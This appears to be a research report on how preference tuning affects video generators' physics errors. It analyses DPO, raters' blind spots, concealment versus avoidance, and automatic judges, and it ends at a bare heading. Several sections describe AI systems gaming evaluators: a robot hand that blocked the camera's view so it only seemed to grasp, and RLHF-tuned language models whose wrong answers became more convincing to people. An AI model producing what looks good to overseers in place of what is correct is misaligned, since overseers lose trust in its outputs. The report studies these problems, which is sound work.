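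Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and game players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They counted a tie as half a win for each side and assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. That allowance covers slips such as a wrong click, which favor each clip equally often, but not an error that most raters overlook, because overlooking an error always favors the clip that contains it.

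### What ideal tuning does to an unseen error

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact form of the model that best balances high rewards against the penalty for drifting from the original version, called the reference model:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) × e^(r(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z

For a given prompt, p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model produces clip x, and p*(x) is the probability after ideal tuning. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it disappears when we compare two clips:

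p*(A) ÷ p*(B) = [p_ref(A) ÷ p_ref(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

Suppose clips A and B are identical except that a vase in the background vanishes in A, and no rater notices. The votes split evenly, so the rewards are equal and the last factor is e^0, which is 1. The vanishing vase therefore adds nothing to the training signal, and if the original model was three times as likely to produce B as A, the tuned model is too.

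### The DPO objective for video

Direct preference optimization applies the same formula in reverse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method for language models, treats the change in a model's probabilities as the reward. A video model can't easily calculate the probability of a whole clip, because it builds the clip through many denoising steps. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), the version for diffusion models uses the size of the network's denoising errors instead.

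Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, give the objective for a common type of video model. Training mixes noise into a clip:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

Here x is the clean clip as a block of numbers, ε is random noise, and t, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise goes into the mixture x_t. The network has to predict ε − x, the direction from the clean clip to the noise. The next formula compares its error with that of the frozen reference model:

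d(x) = ‖(ε − x) − G(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖(ε − x) − G_ref(x_t, t, c)‖²

G is the network being tuned, G_ref is the frozen copy, and c is the prompt. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences. A negative d(x) means that the tuned network now reconstructs clip x better than the original did. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [d(loser) − d(winner)])

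The loss falls as the network gets better at reconstructing the winner relative to the loser. β again limits how far the model drifts, but on a different scale. Wu and colleagues set it to 500.

Every part of the winning clip contributes to d(winner), including any part that shows an error. A vote for a beautifully lit clip of swelling ice therefore trains the model towards both the lighting and the swelling. An error that nobody notices and that is unrelated to anything else in the clips appears in winners as often as in losers, so its effects cancel over many pairs.

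If m is A's current lead, β × [d(B) − d(A)], and p is the share of raters who prefer A, the average push on A's lead is p − σ(m). Before tuning, the two networks are identical, so m is 0 and σ(m) is one half. If the clips differ only in a way that nobody notices, p is also one half and the push is zero.

Errors that raters miss may still be correlated with things they notice. If objects vanish more often in fast, blurred clips, and raters dislike blur, tuning will reduce both the blur and the vanishing. If objects vanish more often in crowded, detailed scenes that raters like, tuning will make the error more common, even though raters never preferred the error itself.

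*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that when good and bad outputs get the same score, strong training pushes a model towards the bad ones because they are easier to produce. The formula for ideal tuning doesn't predict this, since two outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative odds they had before tuning. But real training only approximates the ideal, and learning to draw a sharp vase may well be easier for a network than learning to keep the vase consistent from frame to frame.

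### When only some raters notice

Most errors are visible to someone. In an invented example, clip A looks sharper but an object vanishes in it, while clip B is correct. Raters who notice the error pick B 90 percent of the time, and raters who don't pick B 30 percent of the time. If each rater notices with probability q, then:

P(B wins) = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

Raters choose the flawed clip more often than not whenever q is below one third. The table also shows the results of a majority vote of three raters, and the rewards that best fit the single votes.

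| Raters who notice (q) | B wins a single vote | B wins a majority of three | r(B) − r(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 21.6% | −0.85 |
| 25% | 45.0% | 42.5% | −0.20 |
| 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 64.8% | +0.41 |
| 100% | 90.0% | 97.2% | +2.20 |

When a quarter of raters notice, B wins 45 percent of single votes. It wins a majority of three if all three raters choose it or exactly two do:

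0.45³ + 3 × 0.45² × 0.55 = 0.425

Adding raters therefore makes the label worse. With eleven raters, B's chance of winning falls to about 37 percent. Recording each vote separately avoids this, but collecting more votes then only measures A's undeserved lead more precisely.

Tuning can amplify a small lead. If β is 0.1 in the formula for ideal tuning, a lead of 0.20 multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4. A model that produced the two clips equally often would then produce A about 88 percent of the time.

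A q of 25 percent is plausible because it is close to the earlier 28 percent estimate for Kling 2.5's third-person clips in *Physion-Eval*, where viewers had only physics to judge. But the example assumes that raters who notice the error care about it a lot. If they picked B only 60 percent of the time, two thirds of raters would have to notice the error before B became the favourite.

The same three raters could catch the vanishing object much more often if the form had a box for reporting errors. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent, and that rater's report would count even if the other two outvoted them. The box would also collect false alarms, so someone would have to check the reports.

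### Repair, avoidance and concealment

A tuned model can get fewer complaints about physics for three reasons. In repair, it shows the same events with fewer errors, so a dropped plate still falls but now breaks realistically. In avoidance, it makes fewer errors because it shows less motion or leaves the event out, so the clip ends with the plate still in the air. In concealment, it makes as many errors as before but raters notice fewer of them, perhaps because the plate now changes shape behind someone's arm.

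Selection alone can produce concealment, without any planning by the model. Suppose, in another invented example, that a batch of clips contains 60 noticeable errors and 20 that are hard to see. If tuning cuts the noticeable errors to 10 and has no effect on the others, the total falls from 80 to 30, but the hard-to-see share rises from 25 to 67 percent.

Tuning has removed 50 errors, which is progress. But if viewers notice 80 percent of the noticeable errors and 10 percent of the others, the number they notice falls from 50 to 10. A developer who counts complaints will think errors have fallen by 80 percent, when they have fallen by 62.5 percent. Anyone who checks the tuned model by watching its clips will also find a smaller share of its errors than they would have found before tuning.

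Full concealment requires the total number of errors to stay the same while hidden errors replace visible ones. This can happen if raters keep rejecting the errors they can see. When they prefer a clip in which the cup vanishes behind a hand to one in which it vanishes in plain view, training gradually replaces the visible kind of error with the hidden kind. The table compares the two cases.

| Invented batch | Noticeable errors | Hard-to-see errors | Total | Viewers notice | Viewers miss |
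|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Tuning removes 50 noticeable errors | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Tuning replaces them with hard-to-see ones | 10 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 65 |

### How to tell the three apart

Telling these outcomes apart requires three measurements on the same prompts, before and after tuning. Experts count the violations without knowing which version of the model made each clip. Untrained viewers judge the clips mixed with real footage, as in *Physion-Eval*. Researchers also measure how much action each clip shows, including whether the event in the prompt takes place.

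| Outcome | Violations that experts confirm | Share of them that viewers notice | Action shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Falls | May fall if the easiest errors go first | About the same |
| Avoidance | Falls | May rise or fall | Falls |
| Concealment | About the same | Falls | About the same |

Without the third measurement, a model that shows an event less often would seem to have become better at showing it. Suppose 40 of 100 clips show a plate breaking before tuning and 10 do afterwards, and half of the breakages are wrong each time. Violations fall from 20 to 5, but the model is no better at showing a breaking plate, because violations divided by the number of clips that show the event is still 50 percent.

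A fall in the share of errors that viewers notice doesn't prove that tuning hides errors, since removing only the obvious ones has the same effect. The number of errors that viewers miss is more informative. In the invented batches, that number falls from 30 to 20 when tuning removes noticeable errors, and rises to 65 when tuning replaces them with hidden ones. Real models will probably show a mixture of the two effects, and a model whose videos contain less motion may also have better physics in the motion that remains.

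If tuning replaced visible jumps with slightly wrong speeds, even the experts might record the errors as fixed, so the test also needs some measurements of motion to check their judgments.

### A robot hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about research by Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case of concealment involving a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People chose between short clips of its behaviour, and training rewarded whatever they preferred. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

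OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Raters could then see when the robot had failed to grasp the object, so the same kind of vote could teach it to grasp. The post gives no figures, so the case shows that concealment can happen but not how often. Nothing in the post suggests that the robot had a plan. Raters voted for clips in which the hand was in the right line of sight, and training made that position more common.

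The usual scores for the simulated robots included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque, so people's votes couldn't teach the robots to limit it.

They also saw something like avoidance when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. A program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies became very long. The cause was different, because the reward model had been trained only on early play, but the result was similar to that of a video model that avoids errors by showing very little.

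Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the robot-hand problem into mathematical form. Their evaluator sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever seems best under that belief. They prove that training on unlimited comparisons of this kind favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, which may differ from the behaviour that is best. For each outcome they define:

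overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

If a clip deserves 2 points but seems worth 5 to a rater who missed a vase vanishing, the overestimation error is 3 points. In the original example, a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, so the user assumes it succeeded.

The proof doesn't apply exactly to video. It assumes that the same event looks the same to the evaluator each time, but a rater may notice a vanishing vase on one viewing and miss it on the next. Raters are also shown every frame, so unlike the user in the software example, they could in principle replay the clip and find the error.

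### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for concealment in text, using measurements much like those a video test would need. They tuned small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after tuning, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged story answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run them. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could distinguish real improvement from persuasion.

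| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model built on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because people spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

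Evaluators checking the programs tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the tuned model made fewer of these. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the story task did not receive the story. The language model received only its opening, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models also couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

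A repeat of one of the two story experiments used a newer language model that reasoned step by step, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. With the story cut again and the other changes kept, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn, but doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

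The challenge is weaker for programming. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and that a length limit may have encouraged dense programs. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. In a reply there, members of the original team defend withholding the story from the reward model, arguing that real evaluators don't have time to check long texts.

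The critique makes the story results poor evidence about well-run chatbot training. The faulty set-up may be closer to video tuning, though, because a reward model without access to the story can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, just as a rater who misses a vanishing cup can't distinguish a flawed clip from a correct one. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people accepted more wrong answers from the newer model when it had only part of the story.

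A language model can also argue for a wrong answer, and the tuned models in Wen and colleagues' study invented more convincing evidence when they did. A video generator cannot argue that the physics in its video is correct, so it has fewer ways to mislead people. It can still put an error where few people look or make a wrong change too slowly for people to notice.

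## Do tuned models avoid errors by moving less or leaving the event out?

A video model that can't draw a dancer's legs reliably can still make a clean clip of a dancer who hardly moves. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary preference tuning pushed their model toward less motion, and they designed DenseDPO to prevent this. They compared one model before and after tuning, so their study is much better evidence about the effects of tuning than a comparison of finished models from different companies.

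### How votes for clean clips become votes for slow ones

The researchers took 30,000 prompts that called for demanding motion, such as a figure skater's leap. For each prompt, their model made two five-second clips, starting from unrelated random noise. Two annotators compared the clips on how well they matched the prompt, how good they looked and how consistent they stayed over time, and a reviewer corrected mistakes. About two thirds of the pairs ended in ties, which left about 10,000 with a winner.

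Clips generated from unrelated noise can differ greatly in how much motion they contain. In a typical pair, one clip was clean but nearly still, while the other had the requested motion but also distorted limbs or flicker. Wu and colleagues observed that annotators often favoured the clean one.

This can happen even if no rater dislikes motion. Suppose 60 percent of a model's fast clips contain a visible error, but only 20 percent of its slow clips do. Raters compare a fast clip with a slow one, choose the clean clip if only one is clean, and otherwise call a tie.

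| Invented pair | How often it occurs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow clip clean, fast clip flawed | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | Slow clip wins |
| Slow clip flawed, fast clip clean | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | Fast clip wins |
| Both clean or both flawed | 44% | Tie |

Once the researchers remove the ties, the slow clip wins 48 of every 56 pairs, or 86 percent. Training on these labels trains the model to favor slow clips. Some pairs will contain two fast clips, one clean and one flawed, and those train it to make fast motion cleaner. The same votes can therefore lead the model both to avoid fast motion and to make fewer errors when it does produce it.

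The raters in this example see every error, so avoidance doesn't depend on raters missing any. More observant raters could even make avoidance worse, because they would find more faults in the fast clips.

The instruction to consider the prompt should have made annotators somewhat less likely to favor clips with little motion. But a clip of a dancer standing motionless in a studio matches most of a prompt about a dancer in a studio, and annotators weren't asked separately how much the clip moved. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the slower clip won, so the main evidence for the bias is how the model changed.

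### What ordinary DPO did to motion

The researchers tested the model on VideoJAM-bench, which has 128 prompts with difficult motion, including physical phenomena, and MotionBench, which has 419 prompts about dynamic actions. They measured dynamic degree with VBench, a set of automatic quality tests, and with *VisionReward*, whose model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each clip. VBench's dynamic degree is normally the percentage of clips with more than a threshold amount of motion.

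| Measure | VideoJAM-bench, before | After ordinary DPO | MotionBench, before | After ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree (VBench) | 84.16 | 80.25 | 83.69 | 72.55 |
| Dynamic degree (VisionReward) | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.840 | 0.709 |
| Aesthetic quality (VBench) | 54.65 | 57.25 | 56.21 | 57.51 |
| Imaging quality (VBench) | 55.85 | 60.38 | 56.26 | 61.20 |
| Visual quality (VisionReward) | 0.192 | 0.371 | 0.112 | 0.172 |
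| Match to the prompt (VisionReward) | 0.770 | 0.867 | 0.261 | 0.355 |
| Temporal consistency (VisionReward) | 0.354 | 0.636 | 0.154 | 0.239 |

Every measure in the table improved except dynamic degree. The VBench drop on VideoJAM-bench is small, and with 128 prompts some of it could be chance, but the 11-point drop on MotionBench is less likely to be. A clip can slow down and still stay above VBench's threshold, which may be why the VisionReward score fell more on VideoJAM-bench, by about 21 percent.

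Further training on good footage without preference data did not have this effect. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on about 55,000 selected real videos, the VBench figure fell by 0.9 points on one set of prompts and rose by 1.2 on the other.

In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a popping dancer making precise, isolated movements in a studio. The original model generated a dancer with deformed limbs. After ordinary DPO, the limbs were correct, but the dancer barely moved. Someone counting deformed limbs would record an improvement, even though most of the requested dancing was gone.

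### Pairs that move alike

As a first step in the remedy, the researchers make both clips in a pair from the same real video mixed with noise, rather than from pure noise. The noise makes up between 65 and 80 percent of the mixture, which hides most of the detail but preserves some of the video's structure. They use different noise for each clip, and the model turns each mixture into a finished clip. Diffusion models settle the overall movement in the early steps and the details later, so both clips keep the real video's movement and differ mainly in details such as hands and textures. Annotators can then pick the cleaner clip without also picking the slower one.

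Both clips need the same amount of noise. When Wu and colleagues used different amounts, the clip that stayed closer to the real video usually won, and the model quickly learned to satisfy the training objective without making better videos. They suspect the model learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level.

Training on the matched pairs with the standard DPO objective, which they call StructuralDPO, preserved more of the motion but lost some of the gains in quality. They say this is because the winner and loser now share much of their content, mostly from the real video, and DPO makes the network worse at reconstructing the loser, including the parts that were fine. To check this, they blurred about 6 percent of each of 5,195 photographs, at the centre. An image model's errors also grew in the untouched areas, and grew more with stronger blur. Training against the blurred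 pictures would therefore also push the model away from good content around the blur.

The second part of the remedy is to label each second of the clips separately. In over 60 percent of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment and lost another. A single label for such a pair treats the whole winning clip as better, including the seconds in which it was worse. DenseDPO calculates the reconstruction difference d for each segment and gives each segment its own winner:

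loss = −log σ(β × sum over segments of [d(loser) − d(winner)])

Annotators compare the two clips second by second. If a hand melts in the first second of clip A and a face warps in the fourth second of clip B, training favours B's first second and A's fourth. A second they call a tie doesn't count, so training is less likely to penalise the good parts of the clip that loses overall.

Segment labels also leave fewer pairs unused. More than 80 percent of pairs had a winner in at least one segment, while about a third had a winner when annotators judged whole clips. Labelling each second takes longer, so the researchers used only 10,000 pairs to keep annotation time similar.

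| Version of the model | Dynamic degree (VBench), VideoJAM-bench | MotionBench | Visual quality (VisionReward), VideoJAM-bench | MotionBench | Temporal consistency (VisionReward), VideoJAM-bench | MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.16 | 83.69 | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.354 | 0.154 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.25 | 72.55 | 0.371 | 0.172 | 0.636 | 0.239 |
| StructuralDPO | 84.69 | 79.95 | 0.341 | 0.152 | 0.602 | 0.229 |
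| DenseDPO | 85.38 | 84.73 | 0.376 | 0.179 | 0.632 | 0.232 |

DenseDPO kept all the motion and nearly all the gain in consistency. People who compared clips made from the VideoJAM-bench prompts also judged that DenseDPO's clips moved much more than those from ordinary DPO and were about as good in other respects. In this model, at least, most of the motion lost under ordinary DPO wasn't needed for the gain in consistency, although Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in video tuning between stability and expressiveness.

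Consistency barely changed when the motion returned, but it should have fallen if it had improved only because the clips moved less. So the tuned model probably learned to draw moving things more consistently, and ordinary DPO also taught it to generate less motion. The consistency score combines stability, physics and the preservation of objects, so it can't show whether the physics improved.

Better annotation doesn't seem to explain DenseDPO's advantage over StructuralDPO. When the researchers combined the segment labels into one majority label per pair, the results were about the same as StructuralDPO's. When they swapped the winner and loser in a random 20 percent of segments, consistency on VideoJAM-bench fell from 0.632 to 0.602, but the VisionReward motion score barely changed (0.680 to 0.678). With 40 percent swapped, the motion score fell only to 0.668, still far above ordinary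 DPO's 0.535. Random label errors weaken the training signal without pushing the model consistently towards less motion, as a bias towards slow clips does.

Because the remedy takes the movement in both clips from a real recording, few pairs will contain a ball that curves the wrong way or falls too slowly. Annotators can reward steady textures and correct limbs, but they have little chance to reward a correct path. One-second segments may also be too short to show some errors. If a cup goes behind a hand and comes back two seconds later in a different colour, each second can look fine by itself. In a smaller test, half-second segments gave similar results at twice the labelling cost, and they would make such errors no easier to see.

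### Loss of motion without human votes

Wu and colleagues report that generated videos also lost motion after DPO in two earlier projects, one using the model CogVideoX and the other using VideoCrafter2. Neither project trained directly on people's choices between clips.

The CogVideoX result comes from *VisionReward*, where a reward model picked the pairs. People had trained that model indirectly, by answering the checklist for tens of thousands of videos and choosing between the clips in 1,795 pairs. The researchers used those choices to give each question a weight, and a clip's reward is the sum of the weights of the questions that the model answers "yes":

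reward = w₁ × (answer 1) + w₂ × (answer 2) + …

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. A question about motion can get a negative weight if people tended to choose the clip with less motion. Wu and colleagues note that the published weights link human preference to less object motion.

To avoid improving one quality at the expense of another, *VisionReward* uses a pair for training only if the winner scores at least as well as the loser in every dimension, including one that covers motion. But the dimension scores use the same learned weights. If most of the weights for motion are negative, the rule would favour the stiller clip in that dimension too.

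The VideoCrafter2 result involved no human labels. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had their model make four clips for each of 10,000 prompts, scored them automatically and paired the best with the worst. Their score includes the amount of motion, so still clips lose points, but it also rewards a stable subject, a stable background, smooth motion and a lack of flicker, all of which are easier to achieve when little moves. These four measures could outweigh the one that favours motion, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

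The VideoCrafter2 case suggests that any score that penalises visible instability and gives little or no credit for attempting the motion can lead to avoidance, even if the score doesn't depend on human perception.

Wu and colleagues tested for the bias directly in two reward models. They took 10,000 generated clips, made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame for five seconds, and used the reward models to compare each copy with its original. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher 68 to 71 percent of the time, depending on which frame was repeated. VideoReward, from Liu and colleagues' 108,000-clip project, did so only 18 to 20 percent of the time. VideoReward averages separate scores for different qualities, while VisionReward fits its weights to people's overall choices, so it can reproduce their preference for clean, slow clips. The researchers call this analysis preliminary,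 and comparing two reward models that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause.

If a prompt asks for a figure skater's leap, a frozen video doesn't show it. Anyone who tunes a generator with such a reward should therefore measure motion separately, with a tool that doesn't use the same weights.

### Frozen scenes and missing events

Other studies have found still scenes and missing events in videos from finished models. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,050 prompts about physics. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each clip showed the right objects, the right event and the expected physical effects. The researchers then examined 50 failed clips from each model and counted those that showed a still or barely moving scene instead of the expected motion.

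The last column below estimates how common frozen scenes were among all of a model's clips. It is the frozen share multiplied by the model's failure rate, assuming the 50 clips are a fair sample of its failures.

| Model | Clips that passed | Frozen scenes among failures | Estimated frozen scenes among all clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 2.0 | 26.2% | 34% | 25% |
| Sora Turbo | 20.8% | 24% | 19% |
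| Wan 2.1 | 18.9% | 28% | 23% |
| Kling 1.6 | 18.8% | 24% | 19% |
| HunyuanVideo | 18.5% | 20% | 16% |
| Luma | 18.4% | 22% | 18% |
| Step-Video-T2V | 17.3% | 18% | 15% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 17.0% | 4% | 3% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 16.3% | 16% | 13% |
| Gen-3 | 13.0% | 14% | 12% |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.3 | 7.5% | 6% | 6% |
| LTX-Video | 6.2% | 4% | 4% |

Frozen scenes made up a larger share of failures in models that passed more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. They also made up a larger share of all those models' clips, so the pattern isn't just a result of strong models having fewer failures of other kinds. Each rate comes from only 50 clips, so Pika's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 48 percent, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance.

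Gu and colleagues write that models freeze the scene "to avoid producing incorrect physical motion", but their data show only how often scenes froze, not why. They also offer a simpler explanation for the pattern, that weak models tend to fail earlier, with distorted shapes or the wrong objects. A clip has to be reasonably coherent before anyone would call it a still scene.

The models also replaced difficult events with easier ones. In one clip, a glass falls from a table and stays intact. To test this, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of prompts, each with an abrupt visual change in one version and a gentler change in the other. The twelve models together got the abrupt change right in 22.1 percent of clips and the gentler one in 42.1 percent. For Pika, the figures were 30 and 75 percent, or 6 and 15 clips out of 20. An unbroken glass violates physics if the clip shows a hard impact, but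 a rater who looks only for errors could accept a clip that shows a soft landing instead.

*PhyRubric* counts any clip that never shows the event in its prompt, whether the scene stays still or something else happens. Chen and colleagues found that 25.0 percent of the clips in their test left the event out. The rate ranged from 20.0 to 44.5 percent for the eight open-source models, compared with 8.6 percent for Veo 3.1 and 5.7 percent for Seedance 2.5.

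They then recalculated the physics scores with these clips included, as in benchmarks that rate physics in every clip. If nobody presses the switch in a clip, the lamp isn't supposed to light, so the clip can still score well. Including these clips raised every open-source model's average physics score by 0.16 to 0.59 points on the five-point scale, and models that left out more events generally gained more. LTX-Video-2B, which omitted the most, would have moved ahead of two much larger models. Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B would have ranked second, behind Seedance, although it ranks eighth of ten on the share of clips that get both the event and the physics right.

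The two studies seem to disagree about which models most often avoid errors by showing less. Frozen scenes were rarest in some of the weakest models in *PhyWorldBench*, while missing events were rarest in the strongest models in *PhyRubric*. Both can be true because a model can leave out the event without freezing the scene. LTX-Video usually did this in *PhyWorldBench*, where only 4 percent of its failures were frozen scenes and just 19.4 percent of its clips showed the right objects and event.

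### Can preference tuning explain them?

Neither *PhyWorldBench* nor *PhyRubric* compares a model before and after tuning, and the models they test differ in size and training data, among other things. Some of the stillness probably predates tuning. Li and colleagues say models already tend towards still scenes after their main training. In the clips the Morpheus researchers discarded, the most common problem was an object that failed to move.

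Every prompt describes the outcome, so Chen and colleagues take a missing event as a sign that the model doesn't know how the stated cause produces its effect. That may be right in many cases, but a model might also lose track of part of the prompt or fail to draw a small switch, and it wouldn't be avoiding a physics error in either case. The open-source models scored below 3 out of 5 on average for semantic adherence, so poor prompt following, rather than preference tuning, could account for many of the missing events.

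The low rates for Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1 weigh against the idea that tuning always makes models leave events out. If ByteDance and Google tuned these models on human preferences, as video developers commonly do, the tuned models are still much better at showing the event than the open-source models. Tuning could still have made them worse at this than they were before, or their raters may have scored prompt following separately and penalized omissions. Comparing the released models can't distinguish between these possibilities.

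DenseDPO's before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence. StructuralDPO used the same prompts, the same training objective and about the same number of labelled pairs as ordinary DPO, but lost much less motion. Ordinary DPO's loss of motion therefore probably comes from the choice of pairs rather than from DPO training in general. However, StructuralDPO's matched pairs were also made from real videos chosen for their motion, which might itself have encouraged movement. Pairing clips that started from unrelated noise but happened to move equally would separate the two explanations.

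The comparison covers one company's model, and the effect was moderate, with most clips still moving after ordinary DPO. It also measures motion rather than events. The score for matching the prompt rose after ordinary DPO, so the averages give no sign that the tuned model left out more of what the prompts described, although the dancer nearly stopped dancing. There is therefore fairly good evidence that preference tuning can reduce motion in a model's videos, but the link between tuning and missing events is still a guess. Running *PhyRubric*'s checklist on one model before and after tuning would test that link.

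### Avoidance and concealment

A model that generates less motion doesn't necessarily make its errors harder to notice. DenseDPO's tests didn't measure whether viewers missed a larger share of the remaining errors. Participants compared clips for quality, consistency, motion and match to the prompt, but nobody counted physics violations or checked which ones viewers noticed. The automatic consistency score can't show this either, because it comes from VisionReward, which was trained on people's answers and may overlook the same errors that people do.

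Slower clips could also make concealment look more common than it is. The *Physion-Eval* results suggest that models make smaller errors in slower events. If tuning slows a model's clips, viewers may reject fewer of them because the errors are smaller. That would be a real improvement in the clips, although it would come from showing less.

Wu and colleagues' model would be good for testing this, because its original and DenseDPO versions produce about the same amount of motion. If viewers missed more errors per clip in the DenseDPO version than in the original, slower motion couldn't explain it, and concealment would become a serious possibility.

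## Can automatic judges supply what raters miss?

Experiments with human viewers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a VLM judge, a vision-language model that scores clips. It can check every clip a generator makes, and fatigue doesn't affect its scores. To fill the gaps in human ratings, it has to catch errors that people overlook, but most published tests only measure how well judges agree with people.

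### Judges that accept almost everything

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how well ten models could label a clip's behaviour as realistic or unrealistic, the same task they had given their untrained viewers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, four versions of Gemini (3.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash Lite), two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and NVIDIA's Cosmos Reason 1 and 2. The best J was 19.1 points for third-person clips and 9.8 for first-person clips, each well below the viewers' lowest score for the same type of clip.

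The judges were too lenient. Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted more than 74 percent of the flawed third-person clips and about 90 percent of the first-person ones.

J doesn't show which errors a judge catches. Suppose people accept 65 of 100 flawed clips, and a judge rejects 20 of the 100. If the judge's rejections are unrelated to people's, about 13 of those 20 will be clips that people accepted. If the judge rejects only the most obvious failures, people may have accepted none of them.

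The evidence is mixed on whether automatic judges can catch the errors that raters miss. The best judge did worse on first-person clips, where viewers did better, so judges and people may miss different errors. But in clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed almost no ability to spot violations unless the event was unusually fast or forceful. Viewers also did best with fast events, so those judges probably caught mostly errors that people already catch.

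More frames didn't help much. On Kling 2.5's third-person clips, Gemini 3.0 Pro's J fell from 13.7 at one frame per second to 8.1 at ten. GPT-5.2 stayed between 1.5 and 3.2 points in both views, whether it received 12, 24 or 48 frames. Letting GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reason at length before answering raised J by no more than about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reasoning works mainly on words, so it can't recover a brief visual detail the model missed in the frames.

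### Why judges miss visible errors

Reka tested whether a model uses every frame of a video by printing a random number on each one and asking the model to list them. The model reported 80 to 100 percent of them. When Reka sent the same frames as separate pictures, the model read every number, so the numbers were legible. It also listed every number from a video when the numbers ran in order, probably by filling in the ones it had missed. A model that fills gaps like this could easily miss an object that jumps out of place for a single frame.

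Models also became substantially better at detecting disappearances and unexplained movement when Reka gave them each object's position in every frame as text. They could apparently apply enough physics to recognise these violations from coordinates, but they often couldn't extract the same information from the pictures.

Judges can also report what usually happens in a scene instead of what the clip shows. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clip in which dominoes fall although a ball never touches them. GPT-4o said they fell because the ball had transferred its energy to them. In another clip, the ball misses and the dominoes stay up, but GPT-4o still described the usual outcome. VideoLLaMA3, a smaller open model, made similar mistakes with whole videos but correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame. Training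 it on questions about physics only made its account of the imaginary collision more elaborate.

To measure the problem, the researchers built PriorPair, a set of paired clips. One clip in each pair shows the expected event. The other looks similar but contains a violation, or shows a possible but unexpected outcome, such as a hammer that hits glass without breaking it. A model gets credit only if it judges both clips correctly, so one that gives the same answer every time scores zero, and random guessing would score 25 percent.

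GPT-4o scored 31 percent on the 168 test pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33 percent. GPT-4o was right on eight of the ten pairs with a change of identity, but on none of the nine in which something appeared or disappeared without a cause. Both models are now old, and nine pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the nine misses are a concern, because experts had checked that the violations were visible.

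### A judge that rejected real footage

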